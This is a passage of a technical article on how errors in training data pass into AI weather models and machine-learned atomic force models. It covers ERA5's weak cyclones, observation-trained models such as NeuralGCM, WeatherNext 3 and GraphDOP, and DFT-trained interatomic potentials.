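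DeMaria and colleagues estimated the size of the effect with an idealised storm. They started with a circular vortex of 53 knots, moved it by 15 km to imitate the models' typical position error over six hours, and used least squares to find the vortex at the original position that best matched the displaced one. They repeated this step 28 times to imitate a seven-day forecast. The vortex weakened and spread out until its maximum wind was close to that of the AI models' storms, although it weakened more slowly at first. DeMaria and colleagues attribute the models' faster initial weakening to both the double penalty and training on ERA5.

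Training over several steps, called rollout, strengthens the double penalty. The model runs forward on its own output, and the loss averages the errors over the whole period. A storm's position is less certain after three days than after six hours, so the forecast that minimizes squared error is blurrier at three days.

An ECMWF experiment comes closest to separating these causes. *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* (Philippé, Van den Bleeken and colleagues, 2026) tests three versions of a model close to AIFS, ECMWF's operational AI model. All three were trained first on ERA5, and two were then trained further on the operational analyses, the starting states of ECMWF's current physics forecasts. All three used squared error, and their forecasts were compared with best tracks from 2022 to 2024.

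| Training | Position | Central pressure |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5 only, single 6-hour steps | Similar to the IFS | Clearly too weak from 12 hours onwards |
| ERA5, then operational analyses with rollout to 72 hours | Better than the IFS | Much too weak |
| ERA5, then operational analyses in single 6-hour steps | Most of the same improvement | Similar to the IFS, and better after 36 hours |

In four-day forecasts of Cyclone Mocha in 2023, the model with rollout predicted a central pressure of 971 hPa, the IFS 959 hPa, and the model without rollout 946 hPa. The observed pressure was 944 hPa.

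Philippé and colleagues conclude that rollout has the most influence. Their comparison also shows that the training data has a large effect, since the first and third models both trained in single steps and differ mainly in their data, although the third also had more training in total. Because either rollout or ERA5 alone was enough to make the storms clearly too weak, ERA5 can't be assigned a fixed percentage of the error. The comparison also lacks a model trained on ERA5 with rollout, which would show how the two causes combine. The result shows that a model trained on squared error over a single step can forecast pressure well. Removing rollout improves the pressure forecasts but makes the large-scale forecast less accurate.

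Changing the loss also helps. In *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) continued GraphCast's training with a loss that scores errors in a feature's position separately from errors in its strength. This reduced the smallest scale that the forecasts represented properly from 1,250 km to 160 km and improved predictions of cyclone strength.

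The double penalty should affect the newest models less, because they produce a range of possible forecasts instead of a single average one. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models from Google DeepMind, GenCast and FGN, which were trained on ERA5 and then on operational analyses. FGN located storms better than ECMWF's physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored. But both models made peak winds too weak, and the distribution of their storm intensities remained closer to ERA5 than to the operational analyses, even though they were trained on those analyses last.

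This weakness looks like a lasting effect of the data the model was first trained on, but Chalumeau and colleagues warn that resemblance to the training data does not prove that the data caused it. They found that an earlier version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, had weaker peak winds than ERA5 itself for much of the forecast, so some of the weakness comes from the model rather than the data.

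Forecasts from models trained on ERA5 still contain useful information about how strong real storms will be. Gomez and colleagues fitted small correction models that predict the change in a storm's best-track intensity from its observed initial strength and the output of Pangu-Weather or FourCastNet. Even a linear correction extracted information from the forecasts that was not in the starting conditions. *AIFS-TC* (2026) applies a simple learned correction to AIFS and matches the best operational intensity forecasts, including for storms that strengthen rapidly. These corrections probably work because a storm's surroundings influence its growth, and ERA5 represents the surroundings much better than the storm's core.

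### Warm mornings in Ethiopia

Christensen and colleagues found an error in ERA5 while studying GraphCast's errors. They used GraphCast to make six-hour forecasts from ERA5 states, starting one every six hours from 2014 to 2016, a period included in its training data. On about 7% of days, GraphCast's temperatures over the Ethiopian Highlands at 06:00 UTC (9 a.m. local time) were up to 5 K colder than ERA5's, over an area about 1,000 km across.

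Several checks suggested that the discrepancy came from ERA5. Its temperature series jumped on those mornings, while GraphCast's did not. ECMWF's operational analyses showed the same jumps, but the physics forecasts used as their first guess agreed with GraphCast. In ERA5, the air above the surface was no warmer than usual, and cloud, rain and humidity did not differ from other days.

The cause was a comparison of temperatures from different times of day. ERA5 estimates the temperature two metres above the ground in a separate step, which corrects the background forecast at each grid point using the 50 nearest station reports. If a station has no report for 06:00 UTC, the program uses the nearest one within three hours, or the later one if two are equally near. A cluster of Ethiopian stations often sends no report at 06:00 UTC but sends one at 09:00 UTC, which is noon local time. The program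 then compares a noon measurement with a forecast for 9 a.m., when it is much cooler. It normally rejects the report, because it discards any that differ from the forecast by more than 7.5 °C. On days when the temperature rises less during the morning, the difference can fall below that limit, and the program uses the report. Stations in the region are sparse, so a few such reports raise the estimates over a large area.

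Christensen and colleagues counted a morning as an error event if GraphCast's temperature, averaged over a box covering the region, was more than 1.5 K below ERA5's. In 2014–16, 7.2% of mornings were error events. In the earlier years they sampled, the share was 8.0% in 1980, 3.6% in 1990, 0.5% in 2000 and 2.7% in 2010.

GraphCast learned by minimising squared error, so these mornings should affect it as a solver's occasional failures to converge would. A typical event is about 3 K and affects 7% of mornings. If the input doesn't indicate which mornings are affected, GraphCast should be about 0.2 K (0.07 × 3 K) too warm on normal mornings and appear 2.8 K too cold on affected ones.

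On normal mornings, GraphCast was 0.14 K too warm over the region. The measured and expected biases may agree even more closely, since the 7% applies to the last years of a training period that began in 1979. The five periods sampled average 4.4%, which would give an expected bias of about 0.13 K.

But the measured bias is weak evidence that GraphCast hedges at all. Other parts of Africa have biases of similar size. When Christensen and colleagues compared the region with about 186,000 randomly placed land boxes of the same size, its warm bias was at the 98.8th percentile, which is significant at the 5% level. However, GraphCast is slightly too cold over land on average, and an equally large cold bias (0.14 K) would be only at the 9.3rd percentile, so biases of this size in either direction are not unusual.

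A second test is whether an erroneously warm morning in GraphCast's input makes its forecast for that afternoon too warm. Forecasts that started from an error event were 0.15 K too cold at 12:00 UTC, compared with 0.045 K too cold for other days. A starting temperature about 3 K too warm thus made the forecast about 0.1 K colder.

Much of this result can be explained by the training data. ERA5 is usually correct again by noon UTC, so the data contain many examples in which a sudden warm morning has no effect on the afternoon. Christensen and colleagues see a hint here that GraphCast can detect when the surface temperature does not fit the air above it. That may be so, particularly since the events are not entirely random and a model could have learned to predict some of them. ERA5 does not later correct its cyclones, however. Its storms are too weak at every time step, so no later target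 shows their real strength.

On the Ethiopian mornings, the AI model's forecasts were closer to the truth than the reanalysis it was trained on. This is an exception to the common view, repeated in ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026), that an AI model is only as good as its training data. To find sudden local faults in a reanalysis, Christensen and colleagues recommend comparing it with short AI forecasts. The method works for errors that come and go, but a fault that is always present will mostly be in the AI model as well.

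### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

ERA5's cyclones are too weak, but at least it has some intense ones to learn from. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested what happens without them. They retrained FourCastNet from scratch on five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, with five training runs for each:

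- the full data;
- no state with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which roughly removes all storms of Category 3 to 5;
- a random reduction of the same size that keeps those storms;
- no such low pressure in the tropical Western Pacific;
- no such low pressure in the tropical North Atlantic.

The test used 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with 51 slightly different starting states for each. The models trained on the full data and on the randomly reduced data predicted the storms' strengthening fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated it. The models that had never trained on a major tropical cyclone followed the strengthening for about a day. As the forecast pressure approached 988 hPa, the strengthening slowed sharply, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these models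 predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, the study's threshold for Category 5, but only because the model had become unstable.

This is a case of missing coverage, where the outcome depends on the student's inductive bias. A physics model applies the same equations to storms of any strength. FourCastNet learned from weaker cyclones how storms develop, but this did not carry over to stronger ones. The reduced data also contained many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help. They draw their energy from temperature contrasts instead of the heat released by condensing water vapour, and their winds have a different pattern.

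Leaving out major storms from only one ocean basin did much less harm. Models trained without major storms from either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic still predicted that Category 5 storms in that basin would strengthen, and many forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, performance was similar to that of the models trained on all the data. FourCastNet could therefore apply what it had learned about intense cyclones in one ocean to another, even though its inputs implicitly reveal the location. The Western Pacific test left out far more data, since that basin accounted for about 51% of the removals and the North Atlantic for only about 9%.

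The categories and scores in this experiment come from ERA5. Sun and colleagues set the limit for Category 5 at 970 hPa because ERA5's storms are too weak for the usual definition, even though more than 20 real storms reached Category 5 in those years. A model that did well in this test would still produce storms that are too weak compared with best tracks. The experiment covers one fairly old model. Sun and colleagues expect other models to behave the same way but have not shown this.

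### Scoring a student against its own teacher

The models trained without major cyclones scored about as well as the others on weaker cyclones and on global and tropical weather overall. Average scores hide failures on rare events, whatever reference is used. Scoring the models against ERA5, the reconstruction they were trained on, also hides every error they share with it.

Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes a comparison of about 200 storms in which Microsoft's Aurora model matched ERA5's range of intensities more closely than Pangu-Weather did. The researchers caution that this doesn't make Aurora accurate, because ERA5 underestimates peak intensity. As with the equation solvers, scoring a model against its training source can also penalise it for correcting that source's errors. The winds in ECMWF's physics ensemble looked too strong compared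 with ERA5, but Chalumeau and colleagues point out that this doesn't show they were. On the Ethiopian mornings when ERA5 was badly wrong, GraphCast's forecast was nearly right, but scoring it against ERA5 gives an error of several degrees.

Weather stations provide an independent check. Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, scored seven AI models over India for 2022 against both ERA5 and 458 ground stations. Errors in surface temperature and wind were 15% to 45% larger against the stations than against ERA5. Each model tended to score best against data like those it was trained on. Six of the seven had their smallest errors overall against ERA5. The exception, Aurora, had trained on many datasets and came closest to ECMWF's operational forecasts. GraphCast, whose training had ended on operational data, was closest to ERA5 for the first day and to the operational forecasts after that.

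Not all of the extra 15% to 45% is inherited error. A station measures the weather at one point, while ERA5 and the models give averages over cells about 25 km wide, so even a perfect forecast of the cell average would differ from the station's reading. Scoring ERA5 against the same stations would help show how much of the extra error the models inherited from it.

Rainfall gives clearer evidence of inheritance. ERA5 takes in no rain-gauge data from India, so its rain there comes largely from the physics model. GraphCast, AIFS and GenCast predicted daily rainfall with nearly the same distribution as ERA5's. Compared with the gauges, however, the models produced too much light rain and too little heavy rain, especially on days with more than 50 mm. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the gauges miss some of the rain, which could explain why the models' totals look slightly too high. The missed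 rain could not explain the shortage of heavy rain, because correcting for it would make the shortage larger.

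## Weather models trained on measurements

AI models that learned rainfall from ERA5 produce too little heavy rain over India. The obvious remedy is to train on measurements instead, and researchers have now done this for rain, for surface temperature and finally for every kind of observation at once. Each successive system relies less on training data from physics-based models. NeuralGCM learns rainfall from satellite data and nearly everything else from ERA5. WeatherNext 3 learns to predict both ECMWF's gridded data and raw station readings. GraphDOP trains on observations alone. The clearest gains are in the quantities that instruments measure directly. The new weaknesses appear mostly where measurements are lacking, and in those places WeatherNext 3's developers went back to the reanalysis.

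### Satellite rainfall in NeuralGCM

Google's NeuralGCM is a hybrid model. A conventional solver computes the large-scale movement of the air, and a neural network adds the effects of processes too small for the grid, such as clouds, one column of air at a time. Earlier hybrids needed a direct target for each small-scale effect. Such targets are hard to derive from observations, so developers took them from detailed simulations. NeuralGCM's solver is differentiable, so training can trace a forecast error back through the solver to the network's weights. Any model output, including rain, can then serve as a target.

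Yuval, Langmore and colleagues (2026), in *Neural general circulation models for modeling precipitation*, trained a version on IMERG, NASA's satellite-based rainfall estimates, for 2001 to 2018. The targets for wind, temperature, humidity, cloud and evaporation still came from ERA5. The original NeuralGCM had no separate rainfall and computed only rain minus evaporation, from the water that each column lost. The new version adds a smaller network that reads the state of the column and outputs rain, which cannot be negative. Evaporation then follows from the water budget:

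evaporation = rain − net water lost by the column.

The team ran 37 simulations of 20 years each on a coarse grid of about 280 km, supplying only sea surface temperatures and sea ice from data. NeuralGCM's average rainfall differed from IMERG's by 0.45 mm a day, compared with 0.74 mm for 37 conventional climate models. Over land the differences were 0.30 and 0.76 mm. ERA5 did about as well as NeuralGCM overall, but it takes in observations every 12 hours, while NeuralGCM ran for decades without any weather observations. ERA5 was still better in some regions, such as the equatorial Atlantic, where NeuralGCM put the tropical rain belt too far north.

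NeuralGCM's gains over ERA5 are clearer for extremes and for the time of day when rain falls. ERA5 has too much light rain in the tropics and too little heavy rain, as Yuval (2026) explains in *NeuralGCM harnesses AI to better simulate long-range global precipitation*. Its summer rain over land also tends to peak around midday or early afternoon, while satellites often show a later peak. The preprint, Yuval, Langmore and colleagues' *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024), reports that NeuralGCM came closer to IMERG on all of these. NeuralGCM also represented the wettest day of the year more accurately than ERA5 did, and its error over land was 38% to 54% lower than those of three climate models, but it still produced too few of the most extreme days.

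All these scores treat IMERG as the truth, and NeuralGCM was trained on IMERG, so they have the same weakness as scoring a model against ERA5 after training it on ERA5. This matters because IMERG's calibration can underestimate light rain and overestimate heavy rain, which would make ERA5 appear to have the fault described above. Yuval and colleagues point out that averaging over large cells generally brings rainfall datasets closer together. In 15-day forecasts, NeuralGCM also beat ECMWF's physics ensemble when scored against GPCP, a rainfall dataset it had not trained on. GPCP is only a partly independent check, since both it and IMERG combine satellite data with monthly gauge readings. The Indian gauges are better evidence that the shortage of heavy rain is real, because models trained on ERA5 produced too little heavy rain when compared with them.

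The main comparisons set NeuralGCM against ERA5 and physics models, not against an otherwise identical version trained on ERA5's rainfall. They show that a model trained on measured rainfall can avoid ERA5's rainfall errors, but not how much of the improvement comes from the measurements and how much from the model's design.

### When the targets disagree

Mixing two sources of targets caused a problem that neither source has on its own. Suppose ERA5 has 10 mm of rain and 4 mm of evaporation in a column of air in one day, so the column loses a net 6 mm of water, which incoming moist air replaces. If the satellite gives 14 mm of rain for that day, the model can't match all its targets. Either evaporation rises to 8 mm, which misses ERA5's evaporation target, or the column loses a net 10 mm, which changes its humidity and misses ERA5's humidity target.

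Yuval and colleagues resolved the conflict by manually dividing the scaling factor for humidity in the loss by 100, so that humidity contributed only about 3% of the total, compared with 10% for rain and 20% for evaporation. They justified this by noting that ERA5's humidity differs from observations.

Training on measured rain corrected the model's water vapour, for which it had no measured target. Over part of South America, the model's atmospheric columns held more water vapour than ERA5's and agreed better with readings from AIRS, a satellite instrument whose data was not used in training, though the model overshot somewhat at the moist end. The correction depended on the water budget equation, which connects rain to moisture. A version that predicted rain without the equation kept a distribution of water vapour like ERA5's.

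Yuval and colleagues say that the method takes about 50 to 100 training attempts to produce a model that reliably runs for decades. The model's rainfall also swings unrealistically from hour to hour, probably because the training targets were six-hour totals, which don't specify how the rain is distributed within the six hours. They advise against using this version for periods shorter than six hours. A variant that predicts evaporation and derives the rainfall doesn't have these swings, but it sometimes produces negative rainfall.

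### The start of the monsoon

*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six AI models and ECMWF's physics model, the IFS, predicted when continuous monsoon rain would start in each area tested in India. Knowing this date helps farmers decide when to plant. The true dates came from rain gauges. The test compares NeuralGCM, the only AI model trained on satellite rainfall, with models that learned to predict rain from ERA5.

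The model trained on measurements had no clear advantage. For 2019 to 2024, most of the models predicted the monsoon onset up to 15 days ahead, with an error about two days smaller than when the historical average date was used as the forecast. Masiwal and colleagues conclude that the sample is too small to rank the models definitively, since each place has one onset a year and the main monsoon region contains only about ten grid cells. When they added the years 1965 to 1978, GenCast, which was trained on rainfall from ERA5, stood out.

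This is weak evidence against training on measured rain. The models differ in much more than their rainfall targets, and NeuralGCM had to use long-term average sea temperatures to match operational conditions. The start of the monsoon also depends on a continent-wide change in the winds, and NeuralGCM learned its winds from ERA5, as the other models did. Compared with the gauges, ERA5 is too dry in north-western India around June and too wet in the south-east, and IMERG, NeuralGCM's rainfall target, has the same pattern in a weaker form.

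### Station readings in WeatherNext 3

Google's WeatherNext 3 (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) goes further and learns several kinds of measurement together. It trains on ERA5 up to 2015 and on ECMWF's operational data after that. The same network also learns to predict satellite images, two satellite-based rainfall estimates, best-track records of tropical cyclones, and temperature and humidity readings from weather stations, ships and buoys. It predicts each cyclone's maximum wind directly, so the estimate doesn't depend on a gridded wind field that is too weak near the storm's centre.

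A station measures the weather at a single point rather than across a grid cell, so the network has a separate output layer for stations. This layer takes the network's internal description of the weather at the station's position, adds the elevation, the time and whether the site is on land or at sea, and predicts the reading. The last training stage adjusts only this layer. Most of what the network has learned about how weather develops therefore still comes from gridded data, and the station layer learns what a thermometer would show in given weather conditions.

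Rasp and colleagues kept 5% of the land stations out of training and tested 2024 forecasts on the airport stations among them. They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which measures the error of a whole range of possible forecasts. For temperature at short lead times, the station output's error was up to 30% lower than that of the previous model, WeatherNext 2, and up to 40% lower than that of ECMWF's physics ensemble. Errors were only a few percent higher at the held-out stations than at those used for training. Wind forecasts, which the network learned only from gridded data, improved by just 5%, but wind readings are also noisy, which leaves less room for improvement.

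Part of the gain comes from a better, higher-resolution model, since WeatherNext 3's gridded output also did well at the stations. Comparing its gridded and station outputs is more informative because both come from one network with the same inputs. This is closer to a matched comparison of reanalysis and measurement than anything in the previous section. The station output had the lower error for temperature and humidity.

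The difference still reflects more than inherited error, because the station layer both corrects the gridded data's biases and learns local effects within a 10 km grid cell. WeatherNext 3 makes both corrections inside the network. Forecasters have long made them in a separate statistical step after running the physics model, a practice Rasp and colleagues trace back to 1972.

The two rainfall outputs show that a student model also inherits the characteristics of a target based on measurements. One output is trained on IMERG and the other on PARDIG, an experimental estimate from a separate AI model that Google trained on data from an orbiting rain radar. The table shows which output did better and the largest reduction in the PARDIG output's error, relative to earlier models, at short lead times.

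| Reference | Reduction in error (PARDIG output) | Better output |
|---|---|---|
| IMERG | Up to 60% | IMERG |
| US ground radar | Up to 30% | PARDIG |
| Rain gauges, 24-hour totals | Up to 10% | About equal |

A developer who looked only at the first row would choose the IMERG output, which is the wrong choice when judged against the radar. The first row also exaggerates the progress over earlier models, because WeatherNext 3 trained on IMERG and they did not. These results don't show whether the model predicts heavy rain accurately, because Rasp and colleagues limited their threshold scores to 4 mm in six hours and left extreme rain for later work.

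### Mountains and oceans without stations

The stations are very unevenly distributed. WeatherNext 3 trains on data from about 5,000 airport stations around the world and about 15,000 other stations, mostly in Europe and North America, along with about 3,000 ship and buoy readings an hour. In the Andes, the Himalayas and some high-latitude oceans, the first predictions from the model's station output were strongly biased. The problem is missing coverage, as in the experiment that removed major cyclones from FourCastNet's training data.

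Rasp and colleagues addressed the biases with what they call pseudo-stations. For every hour of training data, they picked 2,000 random locations and filled in temperature and humidity from ERA5 or ECMWF's operational data, as if a station had reported them. This made the biases much smaller without reducing accuracy at the held-out stations.

Using ERA5 values as pseudo-stations where real stations are sparse makes a model learn from ERA5 where it is least reliable. *Benchmarking Generative Models for Near-Surface Data Assimilation on Real Station Observations* (2026) notes that systematic errors pass into a reanalysis wherever observations constrain it only weakly. ERA5 is too warm on some mornings in the Ethiopian Highlands, for example, and a model trained on a pseudo-station there would learn that error.

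The held-out stations also provide little evidence of how the model performs where stations are sparse, because they are a random sample of the same networks and sit mostly where the training stations do. A low error at these stations shows that the model can predict a new site in a well-observed region, but not that it can predict one in a Himalayan valley with no thermometer within a hundred kilometres. Even with pseudo-stations, the station output for Antarctica remained poorly constrained.

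### GraphDOP

ECMWF's GraphDOP is trained to predict raw observations rather than the ERA5 reanalysis. ERA5 uses less than 5% of the available observations, according to the slides *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026). A model trained on the raw data could therefore, in principle, learn things that ERA5 does not contain.

GraphDOP receives 12 hours of observations, including station readings, weather balloon measurements and the radiation that satellites measure from space, and learns to predict the observations of the next 12 hours. An encoder converts the observations into an internal state on a mesh of points about 110 km apart, a transformer moves that state forward in time, and a decoder turns it into a prediction for any instrument at any place. The network is never given a complete map of the atmosphere, so it has to learn from the observations how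 satellite radiation relates to wind and temperature, which helps it predict the next readings. The first version produced detailed maps of high-altitude wind over the Pacific, where it had very few direct wind measurements.

Even this model isn't wholly free of ERA5. *GraphDOP* (2024) reports that the developers discarded some conventional observations that differed too much from ERA5's short forecasts. They intend the check to catch only gross errors and expect to remove it. But such a filter can also discard a correct reading when ERA5 is badly wrong.

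The first version of GraphDOP predicted temperature at weather stations a day ahead with 15% less error than the IFS in the winter of 2022–23. After five days, its average bias in the tropics was −0.1 K, compared with 0.9 K for the IFS, but by then it was less accurate than the IFS in the northern hemisphere. The 15% figure overstates GraphDOP's advantage because its input was about five hours more recent. The developers also note that ordinary statistical correction reduces the error of the IFS at stations by 10% to 15%, which could remove most of the lead.

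A later version did better. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, in *AI-DOP*, compare it with the IFS at the same resolution for June 2022, in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics:

| Quantity | Short range | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 m above ground | GraphDOP better, with an initial error of 1.8 K against 2.4 K | GraphDOP better until day 4, then equal |
| Wind 10 m above ground | GraphDOP better | GraphDOP better until day 10 |
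| Temperature, wind and pressure patterns aloft | About equal for 24 to 36 hours | IFS better, especially for winds and pressure patterns |

Boucher and colleagues attribute the surface results to GraphDOP's direct training on surface readings, whereas the IFS calculates surface conditions from simplified formulas for the exchange between land and air. That is probably part of the reason. But GraphDOP also learned to predict the station readings themselves, so some of its 0.6 K advantage likely comes from the same local detail that helps WeatherNext 3's station output.

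The IFS's lead at high altitudes later in the forecast shows what the physics still contributes. Its equations describe how a disturbance in the high-altitude winds grows and moves over several days, while GraphDOP has to infer this from scattered readings. Models trained on a reanalysis get some of that physics from their training data. As *Learning from nature* (2025), another GraphDOP paper, points out, they learn the relationships between variables that the physics model used to fill gaps in the observations. The IFS's lead may not be permanent, as each version of GraphDOP has narrowed it.

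GraphDOP's errors are larger in winter. Boucher and colleagues think this is because winter weather is harder to predict and because the training data lack observations of winter conditions, such as snow. The first version's temperature error was also much larger when measured against ERA5 across the whole grid than against stations, a difference the developers had not yet explained. ERA5 has errors of its own, but a model that has learned from stations may well do worse in the places between them.

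Training on measurements also did not remove the double penalty. GraphDOP minimises squared error, and its forecasts grow smoother with lead time, like those of the models trained on ERA5. Its developers attribute the smoothing to the loss function and plan to switch to one that trains the model to produce a range of possible forecasts.

### AIFS-DOP and the limits of sparse records

GraphDOP's developers noted that 12 hours of observations are too few to show how the atmosphere has been changing. ECMWF's newer observation-only model, AIFS-DOP, addresses this limitation. According to *Why we should condition denoising diffusion generative models on windows of past observations* (2026), it warms up on two days of observations and then makes a single forecast.

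ECMWF researchers have also used AIFS-DOP to build a reanalysis without a physics model. Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* describes a prototype that covers 1981 to 2022 at a resolution of about 112 km and took one working day to generate. Measured against independent observations, its high-altitude winds were about as accurate as ERA5's at the same resolution. But its humidity was too high in dry regions such as the poles, and its hurricanes were too weak.

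AIFS-DOP's weak hurricanes help test the explanation for ERA5's weak cyclones, because AIFS-DOP never trained on ERA5. The likely cause is its 112 km mesh, which is too coarse for a storm's core whatever the training data. Training on measurements instead of ERA5 removes the errors that came from ERA5's outputs, but the new model's design can still cause the same omission. ECMWF says that ERA5 and its successor ERA6 will remain the basis for training AI models, with reconstructions like this one as a complement.

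Earth is a favourable case because it has tens of millions of observations a day. *MarsNet* (2026) addresses the same problem for Mars, where three reanalyses cover the past twenty Earth years and none is an obvious choice to treat as the truth. Training on observations alone avoids choosing one, but Mars has far too few observations to determine the weights of a large network. MarsNet therefore keeps the structure of conventional data assimilation, and training adjusts it only where the observations constrain the result.

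## Atomic force models trained on quantum calculations

Materials scientists have far fewer measurements to learn from than weather forecasters do, so most AI models of atoms learn from density functional theory (DFT), a quantum calculation with well-known errors. *Moving closer to experimental level materials property prediction using AI* (Jha, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained to predict formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, using about 350,000 calculated values and 522 measured ones. For formation energies, the best models now match DFT more closely than DFT matches experiment, so most of the remaining error comes from DFT. Researchers have reduced this error by switching to a better version of DFT and by adding measurements, but neither step deals with real crystals in which different elements occupy the same set of positions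 at random.

### What density functional theory leaves out

Electrons repel one another, so an exact calculation has to treat them all together, which soon requires too much computation as their number grows. Density functional theory (DFT) works instead with the electron density, the average number of electrons per unit of volume at each point. In principle, the density alone determines the energy. But nobody knows a usable exact formula for the part of the energy that arises because electrons avoid one another. DFT programs approximate this part with a functional, a rule that turns the whole density into a single number.

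The most common functional, PBE (after Perdew, Burke and Ernzerhof), adds up a contribution from each point, calculated from the density there and how steeply it changes. It misses most of the van der Waals force, a weak attraction between separated atoms, because that attraction comes from linked fluctuations in the electrons around two atoms and so depends on two places at once. PBE therefore leaves out a mechanism, as the braking formula does by assuming constant friction.

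*Matlantis-PFP v8* (Shinagawa, Takamoto and colleagues, 2026) cites errors of 50 to 200 meV per atom in PBE's formation energies relative to experiment. A meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt, and the typical thermal energy at room temperature is about 26 meV. PBE also underestimates the energy needed to create a metal surface by an average of 24% across eight metals. Shinagawa and colleagues think the missing attraction is the likely cause.

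A newer functional, r²SCAN, also uses the electrons' kinetic energy at each point. It takes about four times as much computation as PBE and captures more of the attraction at medium range. For long-range attraction, chemists often add a correction called D3, which uses the positions of the atoms and no information about the electrons.

### Fitting a potential

A machine-learned interatomic potential takes the elements and positions of a group of atoms and returns their energy. This energy is usually a sum of contributions from each atom, which depend on that atom's neighbours within a fixed distance. The slope of the energy gives the force on each atom, and a simulation uses these forces to move the atoms in small time steps. A potential that covers most of the periodic table is called universal.

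Baghishov, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Application-specific Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, fit their potentials by minimising a weighted squared error:

L = Σ over structures [ w_E² (Ê − E)² / N² + w_F² Σᵢ (F̂ᵢ − Fᵢ)² ].

Here E and Fᵢ are the energy and force components from DFT, Ê and F̂ᵢ are the student's values, and N is the number of atoms. The weights w_E and w_F balance the energy and force terms. A structure with 50 atoms has one energy and 150 force components.

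Baghishov and colleagues used this loss to study numerical error in the teacher. They ran PBE on thousands of beryllium structures at six levels of precision and trained a potential on each set of results. The table gives root-mean-square errors relative to the most precise level, for potentials trained with more weight on forces.

| Precision level (time per structure) | DFT energy, meV/atom | Student's energy, meV/atom | DFT force, meV/Å | Student's force, meV/Å |
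|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (8 s) | 497 | 458 | 418 | 243 |
| 2 (10 s) | 64 | 50 | 163 | 117 |
| 3 (15 s) | 15 | 9 | 78 | 109 |
| 4 (19 s) | 6 | 8 | 51 | 107 |
| 5 (92 s) | 0.5 | 8 | 10 | 107 |

At the lowest precisions, the students' predictions are closer to precise PBE than the labels they were trained on. Errors in the coarse calculations jump from one structure to the next, and a smooth potential can't reproduce those jumps. As with the equation solvers, the advantage disappears once the teacher's error is smaller than the student's fitting error. At level 1, the DFT energies are also systematically too high, and the student inherits most of that shift.

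The beryllium student models move towards precise PBE results, but not necessarily towards experimental ones. PBE produced the labels at every level, so the labels all omit the same attraction.

### Which error is larger

According to Shinagawa and colleagues, the latest potentials reproduce PBE's formation energies to within tens of meV per atom. If PBE is 150 meV off experiment and a potential is within 30 meV of PBE, a potential that matched PBE perfectly would still be 150 meV off. More PBE calculations or a larger network can therefore reduce the error relative to experiment by at most 30 meV, and may even increase it.

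Real models show much the same pattern. The model that Shinagawa and colleagues trained on PBE calculations missed the measured formation energies of 1,100 crystals by an average of 162 meV per atom. The network of Jha and colleagues came within 42 meV of its DFT labels but missed experiment by 120 meV on 137 held-out compounds. DFT was off by 78 meV for the 125 of those compounds in its database, so the network seems to have added its own error to that of DFT.

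Formation energies make these models look more accurate than they are, however, because many of the training structures are close to equilibrium and averages hide rare failures. In *FP-DeErr*, Amirian, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) compared forces from eleven universal potentials with DFT forces. Depending on the potential, 0.25% to 11% of atoms had a force-magnitude error above 1 eV/Å, and a single large error can ruin a simulation. At most 20% of atoms had errors below 0.01 eV/Å, a common threshold for finding a stable structure. The potentials performed this way even though some had been trained on the test structures.

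Comparisons with experiment also show large errors that DFT doesn't explain. *UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani and colleagues, 2025) tested six universal potentials against experimental measurements of about 1,500 minerals. Even the best had density errors above the 2% to 3% that practical work allows. Two newer potentials, trained on far more DFT data, ran stably but still had density errors of 5.3% and 6.9%. For most potentials, errors in elastic constants, which describe stiffness, were typically 20% to 45%.

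For the ten minerals where Mannan and colleagues also had DFT results, the force models' densities were off by 5.2% on average and DFT's by 2.5%. For the shear modulus of calcite, which measures its resistance to a change of shape, the models' error was 189% and DFT's was 2%. Stiffness depends on how the force changes as atoms move, which is the curvature of the energy, and a model can fit energies and forces well while getting the curvature wrong. For properties like these, matching DFT more closely would still help a great deal. Ten minerals are too few to show how often this is true.

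Some of the errors come from inconsistent labels. A common training database applies an energy correction to eight metals, including iron and nickel, but only in compounds that contain oxygen or fluorine. A model trained on this data therefore has to fit two inconsistent energy scales, and Mannan and colleagues attribute unphysical repulsion between some atoms to this mismatch.

### Changing the teacher

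PFP v8, the potential that Shinagawa and colleagues built for the Matlantis simulation service, was trained on about 3 million structures calculated with r²SCAN and about 60 million calculated with PBE. A tag on each structure identifies the functional, and the user chooses a functional when running the model. The model in the braking example couldn't distinguish simulated stops from measured ones, so it learned their average. With the tag, one network can learn the results of each functional separately, even where they disagree, and training on the larger PBE collection can still improve its r²SCAN predictions.

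The table compares average errors. The last column uses r²SCAN for formation energies and its close relative SCAN for the other two.

| Test | DFT with PBE | Student of PBE | Student of r²SCAN | DFT with r²SCAN or SCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formation energy, meV/atom | – | 162 | 80 | 80 |
| Surface energy, J/m² | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Molecules, weighted error in kcal/mol | 14.6 | 15.4 | 10.5 | 8.9 |
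| Melting point, K | – | 279 | 133 | – |

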